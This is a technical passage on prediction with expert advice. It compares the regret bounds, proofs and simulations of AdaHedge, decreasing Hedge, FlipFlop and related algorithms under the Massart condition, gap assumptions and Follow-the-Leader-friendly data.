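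At d = 0.1, ruling this expert out takes about s/mu^2 = 1,000,000 rounds and adds about s/mu = 100 to the regret. This added regret grows without limit as d shrinks. In a game of T rounds, it is largest when the expert takes all T rounds to rule out. Then d^-6 = T, and the added regret is d^-2 = T^(1/3). The regret can therefore keep growing with T, though more slowly than sqrt(T). For general kappa, the power of T is (1 - kappa)/(2 - kappa), and algorithms that use many learning rates attain this rate. When kappa = 1, the added regret stays at 1 for every d, which is why the Massart condition allows constant regret.

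Koolen and colleagues state the condition using expectations conditional on the past, so the rounds need not be independent. In one of their examples, the experts are all the rules that predict the next bit from the previous m bits, which gives 256 experts when m = 3. If the data come from a Markov chain in which the next bit is 1 with probability at most 0.3 or at least 0.7 after every history, the Massart condition holds with c = 2.5.

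### An expert that pulls ahead faster than sqrt(t)

The first proof that AdaHedge's regret can stay bounded came with the 2011 version, which restarts with a lower rate whenever the summed mixability gap exceeds a budget. Van Erven and colleagues assume nothing about probability in its main step. They assume that there are constants alpha > 0 and beta > 1/2, a segment number m and an expert b such that, within segment m, expert b leads every other expert by at least

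alpha r^beta

after r rounds, for all r from some round tau onwards. The deadline tau is the whole part of

8 ln K phi^((m-1)(2-1/beta)) - 8 (e - 2) C + 1, with C = (K - 1) alpha^(-1/beta) Gamma(1 + 1/beta),

and has to be at least 1. Here phi is the factor by which the rate falls at each restart, and Gamma is the gamma function. Under these assumptions AdaHedge never starts more than m segments, so its regret is at most a constant. The deadline grows with m, so a leader that needs a long time to emerge still satisfies the assumption in some later segment.

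The exponent 1/2 comes from a comparison between the gaps and the budget. For rates up to 1, van Erven and colleagues bound the mixability gap in a round by

(e - 2) eta (1 - w_b),

where w_b is the weight of the leading expert. Given the assumed lead, the other experts together hold at most (K - 1) exp(-eta alpha r^beta) after r rounds. Summed over all rounds, this is at most C eta^(-1/beta), so the gaps add up to at most (e - 2) C eta^(1 - 1/beta), apart from the rounds before the deadline. The budget is at least (ln K)/eta. The sum of the gaps divided by the budget is therefore of order eta^(2 - 1/beta), which goes to zero as the rate falls if beta is above 1/2. After enough restarts the rate is so low that the budget never runs out.

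Random losses meet the assumption with high probability if the loss vectors are independent across rounds and one fixed expert's expected loss is at least 2 alpha below every other expert's in every round. The distribution of the loss vectors may change between rounds. With probability at least 1 - p, the regret is then of order K + ln(1/p).

That expression hides a strong dependence on alpha. For ten experts, a gap of 0.1 (so alpha = 0.05), p = 0.05 and a rate that halves at each restart, the theorem allows up to 11 segments and a regret of about 9,400. That regret bound exceeds sqrt(T ln K) until about 39 million rounds have been played. The actual regret was far smaller in a simulation of 10,000 rounds with four experts, whose probabilities of losing 1 in each round were 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. AdaHedge's regret levelled off, as Follow-the-Leader's did, while Hedge with the ordinary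 doubling trick kept exhausting its budget and its regret rose in visible bumps.

De Rooij and colleagues state that the newer rule, which does not restart, also has bounded regret when the expected lead grows faster than sqrt(t). They cite the 2011 paper for a proof, but that proof covers only the older version.

### The self-bounding proof

In *Bounded Excess Risk for AdaHedge*, Koolen (2018) proves that the newer rule, eta_t = ln K / D_(t-1), has constant pseudo-regret (also called excess risk) under the Massart condition. The proof bounds the pseudo-regret by a constant plus a fraction of itself.

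It starts from R_T <= 2 D_T, which holds on every sequence. Write P_T for the pseudo-regret. It never exceeds the expected regret, so

P_T <= 2 E[D_T],

and it remains to control the expected mixability gaps.

By the Bernstein bound of the previous section, delta_t <= g(eta_t) v_t, where g(x) = (exp(x) - x - 1)/x and v_t is the variance of the losses. A variance is the smallest possible mean squared distance from a single number. Measuring the distance from expert b's loss instead of the learner's can only make it larger, so

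delta_t <= g(eta_t) (sum over k of w_k x_k^2).

The weights depend only on earlier rounds, and the new losses are independent of those rounds. Given the past, the Massart condition therefore applies to each expert separately, and the expected gap is at most

c g(eta_t) (sum over k of w_k E[x_k]).

The sum in brackets is the learner's expected excess loss in round t. Summing it over the rounds and averaging over the past gives P_T. For small rates, g(x) is about x/2, so at a rate of 0.05 and c = 10 the expected gap is at most about a quarter of the round's expected excess loss. The inequality is useless at high rates because g grows exponentially, and g(5) is already 28.

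Koolen therefore picks a threshold eta and treats the rounds before and after the rate falls to it differently. While the rate is above the threshold, ln K / D_(t-1) > eta, so D_(t-1) is below (ln K)/eta. The last such round adds a gap of at most 1. All the early rounds together thus contribute less than 1 + (ln K)/eta to D_T. In the later rounds g(eta_t) is at most g(eta), because g is increasing, so their expected gaps add up to at most c g(eta) P_T. Putting the two parts together gives

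P_T <= 2 + 2 (ln K)/eta + 2 c g(eta) P_T.

The pseudo-regret stands on both sides. If the threshold is low enough that 2 c g(eta) is less than 1, which means roughly eta < 1/c, the last term can move to the left, and solving for P_T gives

P_T <= (eta + ln K) / (eta/2 - c (exp(eta) - eta - 1)).

The number of rounds has dropped out. So has any need to know c, since the threshold exists only in the proof and AdaHedge runs without it. The inequality holds for every admissible threshold, so one can choose a good value afterwards. Koolen takes eta = ln(1 + 1/(2c)), which makes the denominator as large as possible, and obtains

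P_T <= (2 ln K + 2 ln(1 + 1/(2c))) / ((2c + 1) ln(1 + 1/(2c)) - 1).

The proof uses independence between rounds only when it takes the expectation given the past, so the same steps work whenever the Massart condition holds given every possible past, as in the Markov chain example. With 256 rules and c = 2.5, the formula gives about 122.

### How large the constant is

For K = 10 and a gap of 0.1, take c = 10. The threshold is then ln(1.05), or 0.0488. The early rounds contribute at most 2 + 2 × 2.303/0.0488 = 96.4, and the coefficient of P_T on the right-hand side is 0.496, so P_T is at most 96.4/0.504, or about 191, for every T. The leading term of the worst-case bound, sqrt(T ln K), passes 191 after about 15,900 rounds, after which the stochastic bound is better. With c = 1, the formula gives about 25.

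When c is large, the formula is close to 8 c ln K, and about half of this is slack in the proof. The previous section's variance bound, R_T <= 2 sqrt(V_T ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2, leads to a smaller constant by the same kind of argument. The Massart condition makes the expectation of V_T at most c P_T, by the two steps used above for the mixability gap. Since the square root is concave,

P_T <= 2 sqrt(c P_T ln K) + (4/3) ln K + 2.

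P_T again appears on both sides, this time under a square root on the right. Solving the quadratic inequality gives a bound close to 4 c ln K. The table lists both bounds for ten experts, along with the number of rounds after which sqrt(T ln K) exceeds Koolen's bound.

| c | Where it comes from | Koolen's formula | Variance bound | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best expert never loses | 25 | 18 | 270 |
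| 1.25 | one label in ten is wrong | 30 | 20 | 380 |
| 10 | gap of 0.1 | 191 | 102 | 15,900 |
| 100 | gap of 0.01 | 1,849 | 931 | 1.5 million |
| 1,250 | gap of 0.0008 | 23,000 | 11,500 | 230 million |

The second and last rows can describe the same e-mail problem, the one with an expert that disagrees with the best on one e-mail in a thousand. Judged by its gap, the problem looks hopeless for any game of realistic length. Judged by the Massart condition, it is about as easy as one with a perfect expert. (Hedge with a rate schedule fixed in advance can exploit a gap too, but not the Massart condition by itself.)

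If a gap is the only assumption, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order than (ln K)/Delta. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that, for any algorithm, at least four experts and any gap below 1/4, some distribution with that gap forces a pseudo-regret of at least (ln K)/(256 Delta) once T is at least (ln K)/(16 Delta^2). The constant is so small that for ten experts and a gap of 0.1 the lower bound is only 0.09. The bound therefore shows how the regret must scale with K and Delta, but not how far 102 is from the best achievable value. For two experts and the same gap, Koolen's formula gives 60, while the elementary argument for Follow-the-Leader gave 20.

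Koolen states the result for pseudo-regret, but the same bound holds for the expected regret. The chain of inequalities starts from R_T <= 2 D_T, which bounds the actual regret, and it still holds with E[R_T] in place of P_T throughout. The two measures are also close for other algorithms when there is a gap. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the expected regret then exceeds the pseudo-regret by at most 1.1/Delta once T reaches 4 (ln K)/Delta^2. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the difference is at most 11 after 921 rounds. Both measures are averages over the random losses, so the regret in a single run can be higher.

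D_T never decreases and E[D_T] stays below a fixed number, so D_T converges to a finite value with probability 1. AdaHedge's learning rate therefore settles at a positive level instead of falling towards zero.

The proof needs losses with a limited range, because the round in which the rate crosses the threshold can add a mixability gap as large as that range. If rare losses can be enormous, this one round may outweigh everything else in the bound. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) gives an algorithm for such heavy-tailed losses. Its regret, given a gap Delta between the experts, is of order ln(KT)/Delta times a factor that depends on the size of the losses. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) describes an adaptive method with optimal worst-case regret, but on some easy instances that method's regret still grows at least like ln T. To get a near-optimal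 bound that depends on Delta, the paper uses a second method, which works in epochs and keeps every expert's weight above a floor.

### When two experts tie

Suppose two experts each lose 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise, independently. Their expected excess loss is zero, but their losses differ with probability 1/2, so E[x_k^2] is 1/2 and no constant c satisfies the Massart condition. Tied experts satisfy the condition only if they always have the same loss.

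As in the first section's coin-flip example, every learner has zero pseudo-regret here, but the actual regret still grows. After T rounds, the luckier of the two experts is on average about 0.28 sqrt(T) ahead of the learner, or 28 after 10,000 rounds and 282 after a million. Mourtada and Gaïffas simulated a similar case with ten experts, two that lost with probability 0.5 and eight that lost with probability 0.7. The regret of every algorithm they tried, including AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader, grew like sqrt(T). AdaHedge quickly moved its weight off the eight worse experts, so they added only a constant to its regret. The rest came from random differences between the losses of the two best experts.

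A near-tie between independent experts behaves like a tie for a long time. If their expected losses differ by 0.001 per round, the better expert's lead exceeds the random fluctuations only after several hundred thousand rounds. Until then, only AdaHedge's worst-case guarantee is useful.

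## Does Hedge with a fixed schedule already get the fast rate?

When one expert is clearly best, it does. Decreasing Hedge sets its rate to 2 sqrt(ln K / t) whatever the losses have been, a schedule designed for the worst case. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that if the loss vectors are independent draws with a suboptimality gap Delta, and there are at least three experts, its pseudo-regret is at most

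(4 ln K + 25)/Delta

for every T. No algorithm can improve on the order of this bound if the gap is all one knows about the losses. A rate that responds to the data still helps when the gap makes the problem look harder than it is.

For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 342, compared with 191 from Koolen's formula for AdaHedge and 102 from the variance bound. It takes about 51,000 rounds for sqrt(T ln K) to exceed 342.

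### Why a falling rate is still high enough

The proof splits the game at round t_0 = 8 (ln K)/Delta^2, rounded up, which is round 1,843 in the example. Before t_0 it uses only the worst-case guarantee, which bounds the regret by sqrt(t_0 ln K), or 65 in the example. This bound is of order (ln K)/Delta because t_0 is proportional to (ln K)/Delta^2.

After t_0 the proof bounds the weight of each inferior expert k. Write mu_k for its expected excess loss per round. After t - 1 rounds it should trail the best expert by mu_k (t - 1). By Hoeffding's inequality it trails by less than half of that with probability at most exp(-(t - 1) mu_k^2/8). If it does trail by at least half, the formula for the weights gives it at most exp(-mu_k sqrt((t - 1)(ln K)/2)). Its expected weight is therefore at most

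exp(-(t - 1) mu_k^2/8) + exp(-mu_k sqrt((t - 1)(ln K)/2)).

In the example, just after t_0, this is 0.10 + 0.01 for an expert with mu_k = 0.1, and both terms keep shrinking. Multiplying by mu_k and summing over experts and rounds adds at most 25/Delta to the pseudo-regret. This bound doesn't depend on K because, by t_0, K times each exponential is already small. Summing over all K experts from round 1 would instead give a bound proportional to K/Delta.

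The schedule works because the weights concentrate on the best expert on the same time scale as its lead outgrows the noise. The lead grows like Delta t and exceeds the noise for all K experts at once after about (ln K)/Delta^2 rounds. The learning rate falls to zero like 1/sqrt(t), so the rate times the lead, 2 Delta sqrt(t ln K), still grows. The weights concentrate once this product reaches about ln K, which also takes a number of rounds proportional to (ln K)/Delta^2. This holds for every gap Delta, so the learner need not know it.

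Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove a bound of the same order for the schedule sqrt(ln K / t), which is half the previous one. They bound the pseudo-regret by a constant plus a fraction of itself, as Koolen does for AdaHedge. The changing rate adds a sum of the entropies of the weights, which is not in Koolen's proof. They show that this sum is also at most a constant plus a fraction of the pseudo-regret.

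The losses need not be independent across rounds either. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) bounds the expected regret of decreasing Hedge when the losses depend on their own past and this dependence fades with time. The bound does not grow with T, but it contains a term of order 1/Delta^2. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 8,300 even with no dependence. In the paper's simulations with autocorrelated losses, the average regret hardly changed with the strength of the dependence, so the extra regret in the bound probably comes from the proof.

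### Why no algorithm can do better on the gap alone

Mourtada and Gaïffas prove the previous section's lower bound, (ln K)/(256 Delta), by considering K possible worlds. In world b, expert b loses 1 with probability 1/2 - Delta and every other expert loses 1 with probability 1/2. For about (ln K)/(16 Delta^2) rounds, these worlds are hard to tell apart. Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess which of several distributions produced the data, then implies that, averaged over the worlds, the learner follows the right expert in more than half of these rounds with probability at most 3/4. So with probability at least 1/4, it follows a wrong expert in at least half of them, and each time its expected loss is Delta higher than the right expert's. With ten experts and a gap of 0.1, the argument covers only the first 14 rounds, which helps to explain why the constant in the bound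 is so small.

### The same rate without the schedule

Constant Hedge, doubling Hedge and decreasing Hedge have worst-case guarantees of the same order, but of the three, only decreasing Hedge gets the fast rate. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the other two miss it even on the easiest possible data, where one expert always loses 0 and the others always lose 1.

Take ten experts and 10,000 rounds. Constant Hedge has a rate of 0.043, and after n rounds the nine bad experts together hold

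9 exp(-0.043 n) / (1 + 9 exp(-0.043 n))

of the weight. It takes 51 rounds for the good expert to reach one half. The sum over all rounds, which is the regret, is close to (ln 10)/0.043 and comes to 54. Decreasing Hedge starts at a rate of 3.03. The good expert has 79% of the weight by the third round, and the total regret is 1.8. Its rate stays above 0.043 until round 5,000, long after the matter is settled. Doubling Hedge pays its start-up cost again in each of its 14 blocks, because every restart returns nine tenths of the weight to the bad experts.

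| Algorithm | Regret after 10,000 rounds | Regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling Hedge | 171 | 1,334 |
| Constant Hedge, tuned to T | 54 | 537 |
| Decreasing Hedge | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| AdaHedge | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Follow-the-Leader | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In general, constant Hedge with these rates has a regret of at least sqrt(T ln K)/8.5 on such data, and doubling Hedge has at least half of that, unless the game is very short. So decreasing Hedge can be better than constant Hedge even when T is known, and Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend it in that case too, although its worst-case bound is larger by a factor of sqrt(2).

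A constant rate can work well if the learner knows the gap. Amir and colleagues show that a fixed rate of Delta/2 then keeps the pseudo-regret below 4 (ln K)/Delta, which is 92 in the usual example. The prescribed rate for 10,000 rounds, 0.043, happens to be close to Delta/2, which is 0.05 here. For a million rounds the prescribed rate is ten times lower, and the regret rises accordingly. This happens because the prescribed rate depends on the horizon, which has nothing to do with how easy the losses are.

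### What a rate set from the data still buys

Under the Massart condition, AdaHedge's regret is of order c ln K, however small the gap. The algorithms with suitable second-order bounds in a later section also achieve this, but decreasing Hedge does not.

Mourtada and Gaïffas prove it with an example that has no noise at all. One expert always loses 0 and the others always lose d, where

d = (1/2) sqrt(ln K / T).

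The squared excess loss d^2 is at most d, so the condition holds with c = 1. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, d is 0.0076. Decreasing Hedge's learning rate is so low relative to d that the nine worse experts still hold 47% of the weight at the end, and its regret is 49. The theorem gives a lower bound on regret of 25 here, and of at least a sixth of sqrt(T ln K) in general. AdaHedge's regret on the same losses is 0.011. Multiplying every loss by d multiplies AdaHedge's mixability gaps by d and divides its learning rate by d, so its weights are the same as for losses of 0 and 1.

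The example changes with T. On any fixed distribution with a gap, the regret of decreasing Hedge levels off at a value that depends on the gap. The next table shows results after a million rounds for ten experts with constant losses of 0 and d.

| d | Decreasing Hedge | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 86 | 0.015 |

When the difference between the experts is ten times smaller, the regret of decreasing Hedge is nearly ten times larger. With AdaHedge, each mistake adds less regret when the differences are smaller, as one would expect.

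This is true in general. On every distribution with independent rounds and a unique best expert, Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the pseudo-regret of decreasing Hedge eventually reaches at least

1/(7,200 (ln K)^2 Delta)

at the rate 2 sqrt(ln K / t). The argument needs only the second-best expert. For a number of rounds of order 1/Delta^2, the rate times that expert's deficit has a fair chance of staying below ln 2. While it does, the experts other than the best hold at least a third of the weight, which costs at least Delta/3 per round. The constant is again tiny, but the upper and lower bounds together fix the regret at order 1/Delta, up to a factor of order (ln K)^3. No other feature of the losses can rescue it.

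The reason is clearer with noisy data, as in the previous section's e-mail example, where one label in ten is wrong. Suppose that one of the ten rules disagrees with the best rule on one e-mail in a thousand, and that the other eight are much worse. Decreasing Hedge quickly gives the eight very little weight. The close rule loses only 0.0008 more per round than the best, and at the scheduled rate its weight takes about 900,000 rounds to fall to a tenth of the best rule's. By then it has added about 137 to the regret, and its contribution eventually reaches about 220.

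The data don't justify that caution. The two rules agree on 999 of every 1,000 e-mails, so the difference between their losses has little noise, and its trend overtakes its fluctuations after about 1,600 rounds. A learner who knew that c = 1.25 could use a constant rate of 1/(2c), or 0.4, and reduce the rival's weight to a tenth of the better rule's after about 7,200 rounds. Replacing 1/Delta with c in the argument that Amir and colleagues use for a known gap then bounds the total pseudo-regret by 4c ln K, or 11.5. AdaHedge's bound, which doesn't require knowing c, is 20.

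### Four simulations

Mourtada and Gaïffas compared decreasing Hedge, constant Hedge, doubling Hedge, AdaHedge and Follow-the-Leader (FTL) on four problems, and averaged the results on the three random problems over 50 runs.

The first experiment ran for 4,000 rounds with ten experts. One expert lost 1 with probability 0.3, two with probability 0.4, and seven with probability 0.5. Decreasing Hedge's regret was small and levelled off close to the regrets of AdaHedge and FTL. Constant and doubling Hedge did worse, with regret of order sqrt(T). The regrets all stayed below 100, far under the theorem's bound of 342, so Decreasing Hedge's regret levelled off much earlier than the proof can guarantee.

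The second was the previous section's case of two tied leaders, run for 2,000 rounds. Every regret grew like sqrt(T), but decreasing Hedge and FTL dropped the eight worse experts as quickly as AdaHedge did, and all three ended with lower regret than constant and doubling Hedge.

AdaHedge did better than decreasing Hedge when the best expert's loss was small. The ten experts had beta-distributed losses over 1,000 rounds, with a mean of 0.04 for the best, 0.08 for four others and 0.5 for the other five. Most losses were close to 0 and a few close to 1. Here 1/Delta is 25, but c is only about 1.4 if the experts' losses are independent of each other. In a talk on the same work, *On the optimality of anytime Hedge in the stochastic regime*, Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018) also used a simulation with ten experts and a gap of 0.04 to illustrate the value of tuning, and gave its constant as 4.

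The last problem had no randomness. Two of the three experts alternated for 79 rounds in the pattern that defeats FTL, and from round 80 to round 1,000 one of them always lost 0 and the other always lost 1. The third expert lost 3/4 in every round. FTL had a regret of about 40 when the alternating pattern ended. Constant and doubling Hedge incurred most of their avoidable regret afterwards, because they were slow to shift weight to the expert that was now best. Decreasing Hedge had a learning rate of 0.23 in round 80, compared with 0.094 for constant Hedge.

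There are only four problems here, each chosen to illustrate a theorem. Three have a positive gap, and AdaHedge and the fixed schedule perform differently only on the one with small losses.

### How much of the case for adaptive rates survives

The gap case was long the standard argument for setting the learning rate from the data, but it no longer supports doing so. The simulation published with the first version of AdaHedge in 2011 compared it with the doubling trick, the weakest of the three simple variants on such data. AdaHedge and decreasing Hedge have the same order of regret in the gap case and the same leading term in their worst-case guarantees. The remaining difference between 342 and 102 comes from two proofs, neither of them tight, so it is little evidence of which algorithm does better.

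*Optimality of the Subgradient Algorithm in the Stochastic Setting* (Anderson and Leith, 2019) proves a similar result for a method that doesn't use exponential weights. The method multiplies the sum of all past losses by a step size proportional to 1/sqrt(t) and picks the nearest valid set of weights. With a gap, its pseudo-regret is at most a constant of order L^2/Delta, where L is the largest Euclidean length of a loss vector. L^2 can grow in proportion to K, so the bound is most useful when few experts lose much in any one round. A "greedy" variant, which steps from its previous weights instead of recomputing them from the total, does not adapt to random losses, but according to Amir and colleagues, the corresponding variant of Hedge does nearly as well as the original on independent losses.

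The fixed schedule can exploit only the gap, and gaps are often tiny when the experts are variants of one another, as the e-mail rules are. The schedule's scale is also a compromise. Ballarin and colleagues remark that the constant 2, chosen for the worst case, may be too conservative when nobody is trying to defeat the learner.

Data that are neither independent nor hostile expose a different weakness. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, let the distribution of the losses change from round to round, but only so that K_0 of the K experts can ever be the best in expectation, while the rest always trail by at least Delta. The best achievable regret is then of order

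sqrt(T ln K_0) + (ln K)/Delta.

When K_0 = 1 this is the rate for a gap, and when K_0 = K it is the worst-case rate. Decreasing Hedge, with any constant that makes it optimal in both of these cases, has regret of order sqrt(T ln K) as soon as K_0 is 2. If two of 1,000 experts take turns being best, that is about three times the achievable order. Tuning the schedule to K_0 would fix this, but the learner rarely knows K_0. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore use the learner's current weights to gauge how many experts are still in contention. Their learning rate grows with the square root of the entropy of those weights, and the entropy is at most ln 2 once two experts hold all the weight.

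## Can a learner also keep up with a simple strategy, such as following the leader?

A learner can keep up with a simple strategy, but AdaHedge does not always do so. It can have far more regret than Follow-the-Leader (FTL) on data where FTL has almost none. FlipFlop, introduced in the same paper as the current version of AdaHedge, keeps its regret within a factor of about 5.64 of FTL's and still has a worst-case guarantee of order sqrt(T ln K). Related methods guarantee a loss almost as low as that of a strategy chosen in advance, such as a stock index or an established medical protocol, but they have higher worst-case regret against the best expert.

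### How a hard start traps AdaHedge

Suppose two experts have losses (1,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1) and so on, alternating from the second round. Expert 2 leads by 1 after the first round, and its lead then alternates between 2 and 1. FTL loses 1/2 in the first round, when the experts are tied, and follows expert 2 in every later round, so its regret stays at 1/2.

After the first three rounds AdaHedge's learning rate is 1.07, so expert 2 holds only 75% of the weight when it leads by 1. Every gap lowers the rate, and a lower rate flattens the weights, which makes the next gap larger than it would have been at a high rate. De Rooij and colleagues call this a "nasty feedback loop". After 1,000 rounds the rate is about 0.053, expert 2 holds between 51% and 53% of the weight, and AdaHedge's regret is about 13, as bad as on the alternating losses that defeat FTL.

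A higher rate would have solved the problem. While the lead switches between 1 and 2, Hedge with a fixed rate eta adds

1/(1 + exp(eta)) - 1/(1 + exp(2 eta))

to its regret every two rounds. This is 0.15 at a rate of 1 and 0.00005 at a rate of 10. For small rates it is close to eta/4, the most that Hoeffding's lemma allows for two rounds. AdaHedge's rate can only fall, so it can't escape upwards.

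The loop needs a lead that stays small, so it does not persist on random losses with one clearly best expert.

### FTL's regret is at most the number of leader changes

FTL's regret, as the first section showed, is the sum of its mixability gaps. Call a round a leader change if some expert that was in the lead (alone or tied) before the round is no longer in the lead after it. In any other round, all the leaders stay in the lead, so they must all have had the same loss, and L_best must have risen by exactly that amount. FTL's loss then equals the mix loss, and the gap is zero. In a leader change the gap is at most 1, for losses between 0 and 1. Hence

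R_FTL <= number of leader changes.

The sequence above has one leader change, in the first round, and a regret of 1/2. On the alternating losses, the leader changes in every round and the regret is about half the number of rounds.

### Why running Hedge over both strategies fails

An obvious remedy is to treat FTL and AdaHedge as two experts and run Hedge over them. The regret of the combination is at most

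min(R_FTL, R_AdaHedge) + (cost of combining).

Combining strategies adds regret, and the guarantee for this added regret is of order sqrt(T) unless the best expert's average loss is close to 0 or 1. For 10,000 rounds, Hedge with the best fixed rate guarantees that the added regret is at most 59, while FTL's regret on the same data may be 1/2.

The extra regret reflects a real difficulty, not only a weakness of the proof. On the sequence above, FTL loses 0 and 1 in turn, while AdaHedge loses close to 1/2 in every round. Their totals are similar, but their losses differ by about 1/2 in each round, so Hedge over the two has to handle the same kind of alternation again.

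Choosing between the strategies by their regret is also difficult. A strategy's regret can fall as well as rise, so a learner who switches carelessly may follow each strategy in exactly the rounds where the other does better. Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024) add in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning* that most regrets cannot be observed during the game, because they depend on which expert is best at the end.

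### FlipFlop

FlipFlop avoids these difficulties by comparing mixability gaps, which the learner can observe and which never fall when added up. It alternates between two regimes:

- In the flip regime the learning rate is infinite, so the learner follows the leader. The gaps from these rounds add up to D_flip.
- In the flop regime the rate is ln K / D_flop, where D_flop is the sum of the gaps from flop rounds only.

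In both regimes the weights depend on the experts' total losses over all rounds. The learner starts in the flip regime and switches to flop as soon as D_flip exceeds (phi/alpha) D_flop. It switches back as soon as D_flop exceeds alpha D_flip. De Rooij and colleagues recommend phi = 2.37 and alpha = 1.243, so that phi/alpha is 1.907. This rule keeps either regime's sum from growing much larger than the other's.

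On the alternating losses, the first flip round adds 1/4 to D_flip and each later one adds 1/2. In the first 1,000 rounds, the flip periods last 1, 2, 4, 9 and 22 rounds, and all other rounds are flop rounds. D_flip ends at 18.75 and D_flop at about 13. FlipFlop's regret is about 32, compared with 13 for AdaHedge and 500 for FTL.

The proof extends the one for AdaHedge. As before, the regret is the sum of the gaps plus M_T - L_best, and here the gaps add up to D_flip + D_flop. If the learner used the flop rate throughout, M_T would exceed L_best by at most D_flop. In a flip period the mix loss is the increase in L_best, which can be larger than the mix loss at the flop rate, but by no more than ln K divided by that rate. This is the value of D_flop when the period starts. That value grows by a factor of at least phi from one flip period to the next, so the extra terms form a geometric series.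 They add up to at most phi/(phi - 1), or 1.73, times D_flop. Altogether,

R_T <= 3.73 D_flop + D_flip.

The switching rule ensures that D_flop is at most 1.243 D_flip + 1, and that D_flip is at most 1.907 D_flop + 1. Substituting each of these in turn gives

R_T <= 5.64 D_flip + 3.73 and R_T <= 5.64 D_flop + 1.

The flip rounds are rounds in which FTL would have had the same gaps, so D_flip is at most R_FTL. D_flop obeys the same quadratic inequality as AdaHedge's D_T. For losses between 0 and 1, the two guarantees are

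R_T <= 5.64 R_FTL + 3.73,

R_T <= 5.64 sqrt((L_best (T - L_best)/T) ln K) + 35.53 ln K + 5.64 sqrt(ln K) + 6.64.

The 2013 preprint has 4.64 in place of 3.73. FlipFlop's worst-case bound and its bound relative to FTL both hold on every sequence. The main term of the worst-case bound is 2.82 times that of AdaHedge's bound. For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and a best expert that loses half the time, FlipFlop's worst-case bound is 525 and AdaHedge's is 166. If FTL's regret on the same data is 20, FlipFlop's is at most 117.

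FlipFlop competes with FTL's actual regret, but only with the upper bound on AdaHedge's regret. So when AdaHedge does much better than its bound and FTL does badly, FlipFlop's regret may exceed AdaHedge's by more than a constant factor.

FTL stands in for all high learning rates here. De Rooij and colleagues prove that, with two experts and losses of 0 or 1, if Hedge has bounded regret at some fixed positive rate, then so do FTL and FlipFlop. To see why, suppose that FTL's regret is unbounded, so that the experts are tied infinitely often. Consider two neighbouring rounds in which first one expert loses and then the other. After the first loss, Hedge moves weight towards the expert that loses next, so it loses more than 1 over the two rounds, while each expert loses exactly 1. Deleting such a pair can therefore only reduce Hedge's regret. Deleting enough of them leaves a sequence in which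 the experts are tied every other round. Hedge loses a fixed extra amount in each pair of rounds there, so its regret on the original sequence is also unbounded. Whether the result holds for more than two experts is an open question.

### Four experiments with two experts

De Rooij and colleagues tested seven algorithms on four artificial sequences of 1,000 rounds. They set the first loss vector by hand. Every later vector is (1,0) or (0,1), whichever brings expert 2's lead closer to a target. A target of 0 in the first experiment produces the alternating losses, and a target of 3/2 in the second produces the feedback-loop sequence. In round t, the target grows like t^0.4 in the third experiment, where expert 2 finishes 16 ahead, and like t^0.6 in the fourth, where it finishes 64 ahead.

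For each sequence they also plotted Hedge's regret as a function of its fixed learning rate, and the table gives values from these curves. A rate near zero means equal weights throughout, and the worst-case formula gives a rate of 0.0745.

| Target for expert 2's lead | Rate near 0 | 0.0745 | 1 | Infinite (FTL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 123 | 500 |
| 3/2 | 1 | 10.2 | 75 | 0.5 |
| t^0.4 | 8 | 13.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
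| t^0.6 | 32 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A lower rate is always better in the top row, and a higher rate is always better in the bottom row. The two middle curves have a hump, so an intermediate rate can be worse than either a low or a high one. When the target is 3/2, rates around 1 do worst and both extremes do well. When it is t^0.4, the hump lies close to the prescribed rate. At the hump, the weights move too slowly to settle on expert 2 within 1,000 rounds, but fast enough for the learner to lose something with every reversal.

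The seven algorithms were FTL, Hedge with a rate of 1, Hedge with the prescribed rate, AdaHedge, FlipFlop, Variation MW and NormalHedge. Variation MW, by Hazan and Kale, adds second-order terms to the weights. De Rooij and colleagues gave it the variance of the best expert's losses, which a learner would not know in practice. NormalHedge, by Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, has no learning rate to set.

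On the alternating losses, follow-the-leader (FTL) and Hedge with a learning rate of 1 failed, as expected. Variation MW did best because its learning rate was very low. NormalHedge had acceptable but relatively high regret, which de Rooij and colleagues cannot explain.

In the other three experiments the leader never changes after the first round. FlipFlop moves to the flop regime after that round, where its learning rate is infinite as long as D_flop is zero. D_flop stays at zero, so FlipFlop plays exactly like FTL and has a regret of 1/2. NormalHedge also did well in all three, though its published bound does not explain why. De Rooij and colleagues know of no sequence on which FlipFlop clearly beats NormalHedge.

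AdaHedge did badly when the target lead was 3/2 or t^0.4 and well when it was t^0.6. The worst-case learning rate falls like 1/sqrt(t), so its product with a lead of t^0.4 goes to zero, and the weights flatten even though expert 2 keeps pulling ahead. A lead of t^0.6 grows faster than the rate falls, so the weights concentrate on expert 2, the mixability gaps shrink, and the rate stops falling. The theorem on AdaHedge's bounded regret also assumes a lead that grows faster than sqrt(t). Hedge with the prescribed rate and Variation MW still had substantial regret on the t^0.6 sequence.

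These sequences were built to expose differences between learning rates, so they say little about how often AdaHedge gets trapped on real data.

### Switching only once

A simpler way to compete with FTL is to track its regret, which after t rounds is the sum of its gaps so far. The learner can compute this sum, and it never decreases. The SMART algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues follows the leader until the sum exceeds a threshold, then switches permanently to a safe algorithm that ignores all earlier losses.

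Suppose the safe algorithm guarantees a regret of at most g over T rounds, and set the threshold to g. If FTL's regret never exceeds g, the learner never switches and has exactly FTL's regret. Otherwise it has at most g + 1 before the switch and g after it. In either case,

R_T <= 2 min(R_FTL, g) + 1.

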